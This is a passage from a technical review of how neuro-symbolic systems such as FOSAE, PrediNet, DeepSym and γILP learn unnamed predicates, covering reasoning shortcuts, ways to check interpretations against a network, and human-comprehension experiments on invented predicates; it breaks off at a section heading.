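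An objective that favours simple rules can distinguish between sets of predicates that score equally well on reconstruction. Suppose p is above(a, b), q is left-of(a, b), and r is true when exactly one of them is true. If tiles a and b are both in the top row and b slides down, p becomes true and q stays the same, so one rule with one effect describes the move using p and q. Describing it using p and r takes two rules, because r becomes false if a is to the left of b and true otherwise. In this example, the simpler rules use the predicates that are easier to read.

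Learned predicates will not always match human categories. For example, suppose a button toggles two lamps at once, with p for "lamp 1 is on" and q for "lamp 2 is on". A complete description of the button in terms of p and q needs four rules, one for each combination. If r means "exactly one lamp is on", pressing the button never changes r, and two rules for p are enough. Most people would describe the room by saying which lamps are on, but the simplest rules use r. The choice of predicates depends on the regularities in the actions.

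Predicates can also be judged by how much they help a planner. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite earlier work that learns predicates from demonstrations with a surrogate objective for planning, a measure that stands in for the planner's actual performance. Such an objective does not reward learning a fact that never affects a plan, however obvious the fact is to a person. It can also favour one predicate that combines several conditions, such as "the gripper is empty, and the block is within reach with nothing on top of it". A person could sum this one up as "ready to lift", but another equally useful combination might have no such summary.

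### Right answers from the wrong symbols

All these objectives test symbols indirectly, through the output the symbols help produce. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews what can go wrong even when people supply the concept names and rules in advance. In the systems it covers, a neural network turns an input into named concepts, and fixed rules turn the concepts into an answer. Training usually checks only the answer. A reasoning shortcut occurs when the answers are correct and obey the rules but the concepts don't have their intended meanings.

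The main example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The network has a concept for each, but the rule requires the same action for both. If the network turns on "red light" whenever it detects either one, the car still stops at the right times. More data does not help, even if it includes every combination of pedestrians and lights, because the faulty network gives the right answer for all of them.

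The shortcut does no harm to someone who needs only correct answers under the original rule, but it matters when someone relies on the concept itself. The system's explanation for stopping for a pedestrian would be a red light that is not there. If engineers reused the network in an ambulance and added a rule allowing it to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would drive on when there were pedestrians in the road.

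FOSAE's predicates have no names or intended meanings, so strictly speaking they cannot be wrong in this way, but a person's interpretation of them can be. Relational DeepSym's alignment relation is a good candidate for such a mismatch. Ahmetoglu and colleagues point out that blocks in their set-up were mostly aligned when they were in the same stack. "Aligned" and "in the same stack" were therefore true of nearly the same pairs of blocks during training, and either would help to predict which blocks move together. A person who read the relation as "in the same stack" could be wrong about two separate stacks that happened to be in line. Finding out which reading is better would require arranging such stacks and checking the relation's value, not just improving prediction accuracy in the original set-up.

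### Conditions that rule out shortcuts

Under some simplifying assumptions, it is possible to count the shortcuts. Let g be the true combination of concepts in a scene, α(g) the combination that the network returns, and β(g) the answer that the rules give. A recoding α is harmless to accuracy if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in training

The number of shortcuts is one less than the number of such recodings, because one recoding is correct. In the driving example, the scene with neither a pedestrian nor a red light is the only one that means "go", so α must leave it unchanged. The other three combinations all mean "stop", and the network can replace each with any of the three. That makes 3³ = 27 recodings, of which 26 are shortcuts.

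Marconato and colleagues also work through the task of deciding whether exactly one of two bits is true. If the network may recode the bits in any way, there are 15 shortcuts. If it has to process each bit separately with the same function, only one remains, which flips both bits. Sharing weights can therefore remove most, but not all, of the shortcuts in some tasks.

A theorem that they review gives conditions under which the network must learn the intended concepts. The rules have to be correct and fixed, the count of shortcuts has to be zero, and the network has to fit unlimited data as well as possible. Four assumptions come on top:

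- The true concepts contain everything in the input that matters for the answer.
- Each input has one correct combination of concepts.
- Each combination has one correct answer.
- If the network splits its probability between two combinations with different answers, the rules never give any answer as much confidence as they would for the better of the two combinations alone.

The theorem applies to systems with given rules, so extending it to unsupervised predicates requires some interpretation. In a sliding-tile puzzle, the features include every tile's position, so each relation has one correct value. A rich enough set of relations also determines the whole arrangement, as the twelve truth values did in the opening scene. FOSAE can therefore meet the first three assumptions on such a puzzle. Relational DeepSym does not meet the third, because blocks in the same relations can still be at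 different distances, and the network must predict movements in centimetres. The fourth assumption concerns the rules that turn concepts into answers. A trained decoder is not guaranteed to behave like those rules, although near-binary bits leave less room for splitting probability.

Both systems learn a decoder in place of fixed, correct rules, so neither can meet the requirement for such rules. If a fixed decoder built for left-of and above received r in place of above, it would draw the wrong scene and the reconstruction loss would rise. A learned decoder adapts to r, so the other 23 codes for two predicates remain available.

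Designers can still reduce the number of alternatives without labelling any concept. Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to the rules, the loss, the coverage of the training data and the functions that the network can learn. Their remedies include reconstruction and training on several tasks, but they say that finding effective remedies that don't require extensive annotation remains an open problem.

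In the driving example, each of these two remedies removes most of the 26 shortcuts. If the network must also let a decoder rebuild the scene, the four combinations of pedestrian and red light need different codes. The network can then no longer merge combinations, but it can still permute the three that mean "stop". This leaves 3! − 1 = 5 shortcuts, including the one that swaps pedestrians and red lights. Adding the ambulance rule to training instead of reconstruction leaves 3, because a red light alone then has different consequences from a pedestrian. A robot could gain in a similar way by trying more kinds of action, with the observed effects serving as labels.

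Using both remedies leaves one shortcut, in which the network detects pedestrians correctly. Its "red light" predicate, however, is true when the scene contains a pedestrian or a red light, but not both.

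## What the learned predicates turned out to mean

The training objective allows so many codes that the learned predicates can only be identified by examining the trained network. Asai did this for a FOSAE trained on the 8-puzzle by drawing pairs of tiles that the network had selected. Each drawing shows tiles a (white) and b (grey) at their positions on the grid. The figure has pairs that make the predicate true on the left and pairs that make it false on the right.

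### Five of FOSAE's fifty predicates

The figure covers the first five of the network's 50 predicates. With columns and rows numbered from 0 to 2, Asai reads them as follows:

| Predicate | Condition on a | Condition on b |
|---|---|---|
| pred₁ | column 0, row 0 | row 1 |
| pred₂ | column 2, row 1 | column 2 |
| pred₃ | row 2 | row 2, further right than a |
| pred₄ | column 2 | column 2, row 0 |
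| pred₅ | column 1, row 0 | column 2 |

Pred₁, pred₂, pred₄ and pred₅ are each read as a condition on tile a's position combined with a condition on tile b's. Only pred₃ compares the two tiles.

However, even pred₃ may not be a comparison. Two different tiles in the same row can't share a column, so pred₃ holds for three pairs of squares: columns 0 and 1, columns 0 and 2, and columns 1 and 2. The condition "a is in row 2 but not column 2, and b is in row 2 but not column 0" holds for the same three pairs, but tests each tile separately. The two conditions differ only when a and b are the same tile, in the middle of row 2. FOSAE's attention networks can select the same tile twice, so this case would be easy to test, but Asai doesn't report testing it.

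pred₂ may still be a comparison, because when a is in the middle of column 2, "b is in column 2" means that b is directly above or below a. The five readings therefore support Asai's claim that the predicates capture something spatial, but they don't show whether the predicates express relations between tiles.

None of the readings involves a tile's number, although nine of the fifteen features encode it. This is encouraging, because a predicate that had memorised particular tiles would depend on their numbers. But the network must use the numbers somewhere. Every square holds a tile or the blank, so if the attention networks and the predicates used only positions, every arrangement would produce the same bits. Either some of the other 45 predicates test the numbers, or the attention networks use them to choose tiles. For example, if a unit always selects tile 5 as a, pred₁ in that unit helps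 to locate tile 5.

The predicates are numbered arbitrarily, so the first five amount to a random sample from this network. Finding a short description for all five is a good result, but the sample is small. If only 29 of the 50 predicates had short descriptions, all five in a random sample would still have one about 6% of the time.

The inspected network also has far more bits (1,250) than the compact one from the arity comparison (54). By Asai's readings, each inspected predicate holds for at most 3 of the 72 ordered pairs of different squares. If the units selected all 72 pairs equally often, each truth value would carry at most about 0.25 bits of information, and 54 of them would carry at most 13.5. Identifying one of the 181,440 arrangements that legal moves can reach takes about 17.5 bits. Under that assumption, the compact network could not reconstruct every scene with predicates that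 are true so rarely. Asai gives no readings of its predicates, which may be harder to describe.

Asai made all five readings, and no one else tried to predict the predicates' values on new pairs. For the pictures of blocks, Asai trained a network with 10 units and 100 predicates and published reconstructed scenes and successful plans, but no readings. The evidence that people can interpret FOSAE's predicates therefore comes entirely from a puzzle whose input features already included column and row separately.

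### What PrediNet's heads compare

Shanahan and colleagues examined PrediNet in more ways, although they learned more about what it selected than about its relations. Besides drawing attention maps, they measured attention over 1,000 images and found that some heads consistently selected two objects, while others selected a mixture of objects and background. The output network gave more weight to the heads that consistently selected objects. For the video game Ms Pacman, they displayed four heads that attended to things that mattered in play. Attention maps identify a relation's arguments but not the condition it tests.

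To investigate the relations, Shanahan and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. They ran 10,000 images through a network trained on the colour/shape task and reduced each head's output to its two main directions. They then plotted each image as a point, coloured by its correct label. In heads 5, 26 and 27, differences in colour and differences in shape seemed to lie along separate axes. The pattern persisted, slightly compressed, with hexominoes that were not used in training.

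The attention network had no heads like this, although it was almost as accurate on the task, so training on these labels doesn't by itself explain PrediNet's clusters. But each axis in the plot is a weighted mixture of a head's relations, so a clear axis for colour doesn't mean that any single relation tests colour. The researchers coloured the points by existing labels, a method that would not reveal a condition nobody had labelled. The clusters disappeared when they analysed all 32 heads together, which is not surprising when hundreds of numbers are reduced to two.

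When Shanahan and colleagues then removed heads at random from the trained networks, PrediNet lost less accuracy than the attention network. When they kept only heads that attended to both objects, a handful performed as well as all 32. These were almost exactly the heads whose outputs had formed clusters. Shanahan and colleagues describe the results as "suggestive" of a separation between relations inside the network. Someone trying to interpret PrediNet can therefore ignore most of the heads, at least on this task.

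The Prolog program is the most direct attempt to write down what PrediNet has learned. It comes from a network trained on the "between" task, whose eight heads and eight relations give 64 statements per image. Shanahan and colleagues call it trivial to assign a symbol to each relation, but the symbol gives no information about what the relation measures. The program has a precise logical form and visible arguments, but the researchers still "lack any intuitive understanding" of its relations.

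### A relation that roughly tracks size

The most thorough plot of a learned relation comes from *DeepSym* (Ahmetoglu, Seker and colleagues, 2020), the predecessor of Relational DeepSym. DeepSym was trained on data from a simulated robot arm that poked and stacked objects. The objects were spheres, cubes, cups, and upright and horizontal cylinders, in ten sizes each. DeepSym received depth images, which record how far each point is from the camera, and had to predict the effects of the arm's actions.

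DeepSym learned two bits for each object from the pokes, giving four categories. The researchers did not give the network the objects' types, so they could use them to check the categories. Over ten runs, DeepSym put 99.9% of spheres in one category, 93% of horizontal cylinders in another and all cups in a third. Cubes and upright cylinders shared the fourth because they respond to pokes in the same way. A two-bit autoencoder trained to reproduce the depth images did not separate the types. It put between 37% and 87% of every type in the same category.

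These figures are stronger evidence than a few hand-picked examples, but they concern properties of single objects. A second network learned the relation, as one bit for each pair of objects, from the results of stacking. To interpret the bit, the researchers plotted the size of the lower object against the size of the upper object for each of the 25 combinations of types, and coloured each point by whether the bit was 0 or 1.

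When the lower object was a cup, a roughly straight boundary crossed the plot. The bit was 1 if the cup was larger than the object above it and 0 otherwise. This helps predict the effect, because a small object drops into the cup and a large one rests on its rim. If the lower object is not a cup, nothing can drop into it, so comparing sizes would not reduce the training error in this way.

The plots also showed that the same bit compares two sizes for some pairs of objects but tests only one size for others. When the upper object was a cup, the bit was 1 if the cup was below a certain size, whatever the size of the object beneath it. Ahmetoglu and colleagues checked the data and found that a small cup on top hardly moves the object below.

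The researchers describe the symbol as "larger-than" in their introduction, but in their analysis they write more cautiously that it "roughly encodes the relative size". Someone who had only the first label could predict the bit for a ball above a cup, but would often be wrong about a cup above a cube. The label still works in one of the planning rules the researchers extracted, because that rule applies only when the lower object is a cup.

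The plots showed the exception because the researchers varied both arguments and recorded both values of the bit. For the later Relational DeepSym, Ahmetoglu and colleagues plotted only pairs that made a relation true. An empty area in such a plot can mean either that the relation is false there or that the data contained no pair in that position.

### Names from clusters of pictures

More recent work connects invented predicates to human concepts more explicitly. *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* presents γILP, which learns rules for sorting images of red, blue or yellow circles, squares and triangles into positive and negative examples. In the hardest task, "two-pair", a positive image contains two pairs of matching shapes, and only one of the pairs also matches in colour.

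γILP groups similar shapes into clusters and uses one variable for each cluster. One of the rules it learned for two-pair was

Positive ← p₁(V, R)

where V and R are clusters of triangles in different colours. The symbol p₁ is a placeholder without a name. By definition, p₁(V, R) is true when the image contains at least one shape from V and at least one from R. No part of γILP compares the two shapes to obtain this value.

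To name the placeholder, the researchers gave pictures from both clusters to a large language model and asked how the two sets were related. The answer was "same shape (triangle) with different colors". Another rule led to the same description for circles. The researchers then merged the two into a general rule, which classifies an image as positive if it contains two objects of the same shape but different colours. This generality comes from the naming and merging steps, since the original p₁ would be false for an image with two circles of different colours and no triangles.

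The merged rule accepts every positive image (a recall of 1) but also some negative ones (a precision below 1), because it ignores the pair that has to match in colour. γILP's best accuracy on this task over ten runs was 75%. Another reported rule, about triangles of different colours, had a precision of 0.5. Since half the images were positive, an image that satisfied this rule was no more likely than any other to be positive, which shows that a readable rule can be useless for the task. On two simpler tasks, detecting any red shape and detecting any triangle, the merged rules had perfect precision and recall.

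The evidence for the names is that GPT-5, GPT-o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave descriptions that the researchers counted as equivalent, though they were fairly generous in doing so. For one cluster, GPT-5 described all the shapes as triangles, while Gemini described them all as isosceles triangles. These labels would give different predictions for a triangle with three unequal sides. The agreement between models suggests that the pictures have an obvious description, but none of the models had to predict a placeholder's value on a new image.

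The same experiments include a rare comparison with propositional rules. The researchers ran RIPPER, an older rule-learning program, on similar clusters, using only whether each cluster was present. For the red-shape task, it produced three rules, each based on a different cluster. From the pictures in those clusters, the researchers could tell that any red shape made an image positive. For the two-pair task, one rule required clusters 8, 6 and 0 to all be absent, and the researchers could find no concept behind it.

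p₁(V, R) has the same truth value as the propositional statement "V is present and R is present", which RIPPER could also have used as a condition. Because the placeholder adds nothing that a propositional code can't express, the difference in readability comes from the conditions the two programs chose and from RIPPER's use of absent clusters, rather than from the use of predicates. The researchers also do not report asking language models to name RIPPER's rules.

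### Names from definitions

Crespo-Fernández, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning and Refinement of Causal Models through Dynamic Predicate Invention*, avoid much of this guesswork by using a logic program instead of a neural network. Their agent has to cross a grid in the game MiniHack without stepping into lava. It starts with basic predicates that a person has written, along with templates for rules. One template, for example, is

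P(X, Y) ← Q(X, Z), R(Z, Y)

When the agent fails to predict a change, the program fills in a template to explain it. If part of the explanation matches no known predicate, the program invents one and tries to define it in terms of other predicates, and ultimately the basic ones. It removes any rule whose predictions prove false. After 23 steps in one run, the model had 43 rules, 28 of which defined invented predicates.

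Crespo-Fernández and colleagues interpret one of these predicates, p₂, as "moving" and another, p₅, as "moving into lava". The program uses p₂ in its rules for moving and for dying, as a person might. The researchers illustrate the match for some of the rules by colouring the relevant squares in a picture of the game. They chose the names themselves and did not score the fit or ask independent readers to judge it.

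Even so, these names are easier to verify than those for a neural predicate. A person can replace each invented predicate with its definition until only basic predicates remain, then compare the result with the name. This could be tedious with 28 definitions, but it does not require guessing from examples. It works because people chose the basic predicates and already know what they mean. Crespo-Fernández and colleagues hope to learn the basic predicates too in future, perhaps with neural networks. The definitions would then end in anonymous predicates, which a person would again have to interpret from examples.

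### Checking a reading against the network

Inspecting a neural predicate can suggest an interpretation and sometimes refute one, as DeepSym's plots refuted "larger-than". A few examples are not enough to confirm an interpretation, and the predicate may not have a simple one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI systems work internally, points out that a concept can be coherent and reusable within a network yet have no natural human description. A fair assessment of FOSAE would therefore have to cover all 50 predicates and count those that nobody can describe.

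A reading written as a formula can be checked without human judges. A computer could run pred₃ on all 5,184 tuples of two different objects in the 8-puzzle and compare the results with Asai's reading. The reading is true of 216 tuples, because it covers three pairs of squares, each with 72 ordered pairs of objects. Accuracy would be a poor score, since a reading of "always false" would be right about 96% of the time if Asai's reading were correct.

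Suppose that pred₃ also requires a to be an odd-numbered tile. Four of the nine objects are odd-numbered tiles, so the predicate is true of only 96 tuples. Asai's reading would still match the network's output on 97.7% of all tuples. Its recall would be 1, but its precision would be only 0.44, which would show that the reading is missing a condition. Asai reports no such check.

Researchers who study image networks already use similar measures. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) scores learned concept detectors by precision and recall on images that people had already labelled, instead of collecting new human judgements. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) compares how neurons respond to images that fit their labels and images that do not. For some neurons, the difference was not statistically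 significant, so the test did not support their labels.

These measures show whether a description fits, but not whether a person can arrive at it or use it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a suitable test, in which a person studies a machine's concept and then predicts its value on new examples. If nobody can run the concept on those examples, the paper suggests measuring whether the person gets better at a related task, such as chess. FOSAE does not need this fallback, because its predicate networks can be run on any pair of tiles.

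Such tests are uncommon. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, finds that researchers most often ask human judges to rate a description beside examples that strongly activate the feature. Those ratings favour any description that fits the examples. Papers sometimes claim transparency before measuring it. *Predicate Neuron* (2026) presents a unit that computes logical relations and suggests that it makes a network more explainable, but adds that experiments to measure this "are yet to be conducted".

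The choice of new examples matters as much as their number. By Asai's reading, pred₃ is false for 69 of the 72 ordered pairs of different squares, and only three of those 69 have both tiles in row 2 with a to the right of b. A test that drew its false cases at random would therefore rarely reveal that a person had overlooked the order of the tiles.

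## Whether people understand unnamed predicates

Only Asai interpreted FOSAE's predicates, and DeepSym's designers interpreted its relation. Most experiments with independent readers come from inductive logic programming (ILP), a branch of machine learning in which a program uses known facts to search for logical rules that fit true and false examples of a relation. Some ILP systems also invent predicates to shorten their rules, and *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) reports that these predicates typically remain unnamed in the finished rules. Readers of such rules see unnamed symbols, as readers of FOSAE's code do, but they can also see how each symbol is defined.

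### Measuring comprehension

In 1988, the AI researcher Donald Michie distinguished three grades of machine learning. A weak learner gets better at predicting as it receives more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbolic form. An ultra-strong learner also teaches this to a person, who then performs better than they would by studying the data alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) still recommends the ultra-strong criterion because it lets researchers test the quality of an explanation empirically.

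To test the criterion, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, needed a measure of understanding. They define the comprehensibility of a program as the average accuracy with which people can use it to classify new, randomly drawn cases "after brief study and without further sight". The model is a school comprehension test, in which a child reads a passage and answers questions about it. Let C(S, E) be the accuracy of people S who have studied only the examples E, and C(S, M(E)) the accuracy of people who have studied the program that machine M learned from E. The machine is ultra-strong if

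C(S, M(E)) > C(S, E)

Muggleton and colleagues separately measure recognition, which is the proportion of people who give the correct everyday name to a predicate with a machine-made label. Together, the two measures cover most of what makes a predicate readable.

### Family relations under machine-made labels

Schmid, Zeller and colleagues (2017), in *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, first reported the main experiment on unnamed predicates, and the 2018 paper includes it as experiment 1. The participants were 78 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück who had taken at least one course in Prolog. They saw a family tree, a list of facts such as father(bill, ted), and a program that defined a relation p. One version of the program for grandparent was

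p(X, Y) ← p₁(X, Z), p₁(Z, Y)

p₁(X, Y) ← father(X, Y)

p₁(X, Y) ← mother(X, Y)

Here p₁ is an invented predicate that means "parent". To decide whether p(bill, bob) is true, a student has to find someone who is a child of Bill and a parent of Bob. Ted is both, so the answer is yes.

The researchers always labelled the target relation p, but varied three other things. Some students saw everyday names, while others saw q₁ and q₂ instead of father and mother, and two-letter strings instead of people's names. Each student received two programs with the invented predicate and two without it. Some students had to suggest a name for p before answering questions about it, and others afterwards.

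Each program came with seven questions. Five asked whether p was true of a given pair, and two asked which people would make it true. Every question had a "don't know" option, which scored nothing. A student who guessed every answer would get about three right (5 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4). Students could see the program while answering, so the scores measure how well they could apply a definition in front of them. This is easier than applying it "without further sight", as the formal definition requires.

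Everyday names raised the average score for all four relations, but the main effect was significant only for grandfather (p = 0.03). In a pilot study at Imperial College London, 13 of 16 computer science students answered every question correctly, and Schmid and colleagues conclude that this more experienced group gained nothing from everyday names. Everyday names may therefore help most when people find the logic difficult.

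The invented predicate shortened great-grandparent from 96 symbols to 24 and grandparent from 36 to 21, counting every predicate symbol and variable. It made little difference to ancestor (30 to 27) and slightly lengthened grandfather (18 to 21). The researchers expected it to help most with great-grandparent. It did so only for students who saw unfamiliar names in the program and answered the questions before naming the predicate, and even that effect was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.09). If the invented predicate had no effect in any of the four combinations of names and question order for this program, at least one would still give a p-value of 0.09 or lower about 31% of the time, assuming the four tests were independent. The researchers count their hypothesis as partially confirmed, which seems generous.

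Other experiments suggest why shorter programs need not be easier to understand. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) concerns rules that repeat the same group of conditions. Naming the group shortens the rules but gives the reader another idea to keep in mind. The researchers expected names to save time overall, but *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) reports that defining such groups explicitly consistently slowed people down and affected their accuracy much less.

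"Parent" is also a very familiar concept. Schmid and colleagues did not study predicates that are new to the reader, leaving them for later work, although an unsupervised network is likely to produce many of them.

### Correct names and correct answers

Students who named a relation correctly answered more of the questions about it:

| Relation | Students who named it correctly | Average score with a correct name | Average score with an incorrect name |
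|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 of 78 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 of 78 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 of 78 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 of 78 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

All four differences were significant (p < 0.001). The last column excludes students who gave no name, who mostly did even worse. For the first three relations, students who gave an incorrect name scored well above three, so they could often apply a definition without recognising what it defined. With ancestor, whose definition refers to itself, they did no better than guessing, but students always did ancestor last, so tiredness may have lowered their scores.

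The figure of 28 for grandfather may not be reliable. In both papers, the printed version with the invented predicate is

p(X, Y) ← p₁(X, Z), father(Z, Y)

This means X is a parent of Y's father. It is true of Matilda and her grandson Harry, although Matilda is a grandmother, and false of Jake and his grandson Ted, because Ted is the son of Jake's daughter. If this is only a printing error, it does not affect the results. But if the students saw the program in this form, "grandfather" was the wrong name for everyone given the version with p₁, and any student who used it did not understand the program.

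A score near five can also come from a consistent misreading. A student who mistook grandparent for "grandfather", one of the common incorrect names, would answer five of the seven published questions correctly and miss only those involving the grandmothers Mary and Alice. That score is almost exactly the average for incorrect names.

The link between naming and score doesn't prove that finding a name causes understanding. The researchers did not choose who would find the correct name, and students who are good at Prolog would probably do better at both tasks. Muggleton and colleagues acknowledge that the reverse is also possible, since working through the questions may help a student recognise the relation.

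The researchers did control when students had to think of a name. If naming caused understanding, students who named p first should have scored higher, but in general they did not. This is some evidence against a causal effect, but it isn't conclusive, because students who are asked for a name may not find the right one. In the pilot study, about a third of the students made notes on their questionnaires, and some had named the predicates before answering without being told to, so people who find names useful may look for them anyway.

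A better test would give some readers the correct name and withhold it from others. Nazari, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Explanations for Program Synthesizers*, come closer to this with computer-written programs whose parts have labels such as g1 and g2. In one program, g2 keeps the numbers in a list that have no larger number in the list, then returns the first of them. The name "findLargestElement" makes it obvious that this is a roundabout way to find the largest number. Their system proposes such names and checks them before showing them to a user. In a study with 18 student programmers, its names raised a measure of comprehension from 18% to 76%. But Nazari and colleagues also observed that misleading names severely reduce comprehension. If the students in the comparison saw poor names instead of neutral labels, some of the difference comes from the harm those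 names did.

### A rule that students could apply but not find

In experiment 2, Muggleton and colleagues tested the ultra-strong criterion directly. They disguised grandparent as a problem in fictitious chemistry, replacing people with invented substances and calling the target relation "exothermic". The ILP system Metagol learned the relation from a few positive and negative examples. Metagol's definition had four rules, which matches the version of grandparent without an invented predicate.

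The participants were 43 students with a good background in Prolog. The researchers gave 22 of them the examples and asked them to work out the rules. Thirteen tried to write an answer, but only one was correct. The other answers were often too narrow to cover every positive example or broad enough to include negative ones. The students then answered seven questions like those in experiment 1, studied Metagol's rules and answered seven more. Excluding the student who had found the rules, the average score rose from 1.76 to 5.24 (p < 0.001).

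Practice with the questions could explain some of this increase, but Metagol's rules also helped the other 21 students, who had done an unrelated task instead of practising. They scored 4.33, which was far above 1.76 and not significantly different from 5.24 (p = 0.119).

The size of the benefit is harder to judge. The score of 1.76 is below the three expected from guessing, which suggests that many students chose "don't know". If the rules had only made them confident enough to guess, their average would have risen to about three without any understanding. The remaining increase, from three to 4.33 or 5.24, is better evidence that they could apply the rules, though these scores are still consistent with many mistakes. Muggleton and colleagues call the result the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning. The experiment used a written definition of a disguised familiar relation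 and did not test whether people understand invented predicates.

### When an explanation makes people worse

Later experiments show that rules learned by a machine can also reduce people's performance. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), people learned a simple two-player game, the Island Game, with the help of pictures and text based on ILP rules. After brief study, these explanations could either improve or worsen their understanding of the game.

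The researchers explain the difference with what they call a cognitive window. An explanation, even a correct one, helps only if it is short enough for a person to take in and takes less mental effort to apply than solving the problem unaided. A precise definition of a predicate may therefore be worse than none if the reader has to track many intermediate steps to use it.

The order in which people learn concepts also affects how well they understand them. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, taught people with no background in programming to sort objects by a method that repeatedly merges two ordered groups. People understood more when they learned to merge before learning to sort. Explanations also helped them adapt their sorting strategies. A list of invented predicates may therefore be easier to learn if each one comes after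 the predicates in its definition.

In a more recent trial, explanations did not help overall. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, taught people to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit by choosing the most informative test. With six possible faults, a test that splits them three and three provides 1 bit of information, while one that splits them one and five provides about 0.65. An ILP system learned the strategy as a program with five invented predicates. Large language models, instructed to give the predicates intuitive names, then translated the program into plain English.

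Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned without explanations, 62 received the explanations from the language models, and 42 received short ones written by experts. All then chose tests for new circuits and for two similar problems, one about blocked water pipes and one about searching an ordered list. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41). But language models acting as judges had rated the machine-written explanations above templates from earlier studies in which people had benefited.

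Ai and colleagues then looked separately at the 56 people who had done best on their first question. In this group, the experts' short explanations improved performance on circuits compared with no explanation (p = 0.046), while the machine-written ones did not. This analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating. The result fits the idea of a cognitive window, because the experts stated only the main rule and the language models wrote at greater length.

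### Definitions in familiar terms

A written definition can be hard to use even when every term in it has a clear meaning. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this with signal temporal logic, a language for stating what must be true at particular times. The 62 participants, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, saw the starting position in a game of capture the flag and a formula that restricted how a team could move. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win.

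The average accuracy was 45%. Half of the formulas guaranteed a win, so a person who always said yes would have scored about 50%. People accepted formulas too readily, and were wrong more often than right when a formula permitted a losing plan. Those familiar with formal methods were more accurate but tended to be overconfident. Translating the formula into English or drawing it as a decision tree made no significant difference. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that claimed such formulas were interpretable, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

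This task is harder than the one in the ILP experiments, because it requires a judgement about every possible plan, while a question such as p(bill, bob) concerns one pair. People can also do much better with suitable tools. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes an interface that lets people use a related temporal logic to ask about an agent's behaviour. People with no training in logic learned to read and write its queries, although some had trouble with constraints and with the notation for relations between agents.

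### From written definitions to neural predicates

The ILP experiments are only indirect evidence about FOSAE, because their participants could look up the definition of every predicate. A predicate network's only definition is its weights, which determine an output for each argument tuple. Hardly anyone could work out from the weights when the predicate is true, so in practice people have to infer this from examples, which can fit more than one rule.

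The first part of experiment 2 is closer to this situation. The students had examples of a binary relation but no definition, and only one in 22 found the rule, although it was no more complicated than grandparent. This suggests that people may not easily recognise a relation from its true and false cases.

The students' task was harder than studying FOSAE in two ways. Grandparent depends on a third person who is not one of the arguments, while the value of a FOSAE predicate depends only on the features of the selected objects, which a picture can show. The students also had only a few examples, whereas someone with access to a predicate network can choose any pair of tiles and see its value. But the students' task was easier in that they already knew the relation in another form, while a learned predicate may not correspond to anything its reader knows.

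Researchers have run more direct tests on concepts that neural networks learned from text without labels. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), people saw four highlighted examples and had to pick the one that did not fit the concept shared by the other three. They received no definition, so the test measures whether people can recognise a pattern from the examples alone. A similar test for FOSAE could show three pairs of tiles that make a predicate true and one that makes it false.

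Researchers could also apply Muggleton and colleagues' test to Asai's readings, since "a is in column 2, and b is in column 2 and row 0" is a written definition. People would probably do well, because the definition is short and its terms are familiar. But their scores would show only that they understood Asai's definition, and somebody would still have to check it against the network.

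## Attaching human words to learned predicates

Students who found the right name for a family relation answered more questions about it correctly, and misleading names made computer programs harder to understand. One response is to give predicates human names from the start, so that nobody has to guess them from examples. Researchers have tried fixing a list of names before training, defining new predicates in terms of named ones, and asking a large pretrained model to propose names. People have to do different work for each method, and none guarantees that a predicate behaves as its name suggests.

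### A vocabulary fixed in advance

Asai proposed partial supervision to bring human symbols into a system like FOSAE. For example, a person could reserve pred₁ for left-of and label a few hundred pairs of tiles by whether the relation holds. Training would then minimise the reconstruction loss plus a penalty for errors on those pairs. The other 49 predicates would remain unnamed.

ROSAME, which Kai Xi, Stephen Gould and Sylvie Thiébaux introduced in 2024, trains on sequences of images without labels for which predicates are true in each image. A person supplies the names and argument types of the predicates and actions, the objects, and the action that leads from each image to the next. A vision network predicts which predicates hold in each image, while another component learns the preconditions and effects of the actions. The two train together, so the predicted states have to fit the learned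 rules.

In their 2026 follow-up, Xi and colleagues removed the action labels, so the network must also predict the actions. Mistakes in the predicted states, actions and rules can then reinforce one another. To correct them, an optimisation program searches for the logically consistent combination closest to the predictions, and the network trains on the result. A person still has to list the predicates and actions with their argument types.

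Without any labelled states, a network could attach the listed names to the wrong predicates. Suppose the list contains holding(a) and on-table(a), and the robot only picks blocks up from the table and puts them back. The network could use "holding" for blocks on the table and "on-table" for blocks in the hand. It would fit the images and actions equally well, because the loss does not depend on the names. This is an inference from the set-up, not a reported failure. A reader would notice this swap, since the learned rule would be that picking up a block makes on-table true, but a swap between less familiar predicates could go unnoticed. A few labelled truth values would prevent it, so partial supervision would be useful even when every predicate has a name.

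The other drawback is that the network can't learn a condition missing from the list. A person can easily write down everything that matters in a sliding-tile puzzle, but for a kitchen they would have to anticipate the relevant conditions before the robot had attempted any task.

### Definitions that a person can read

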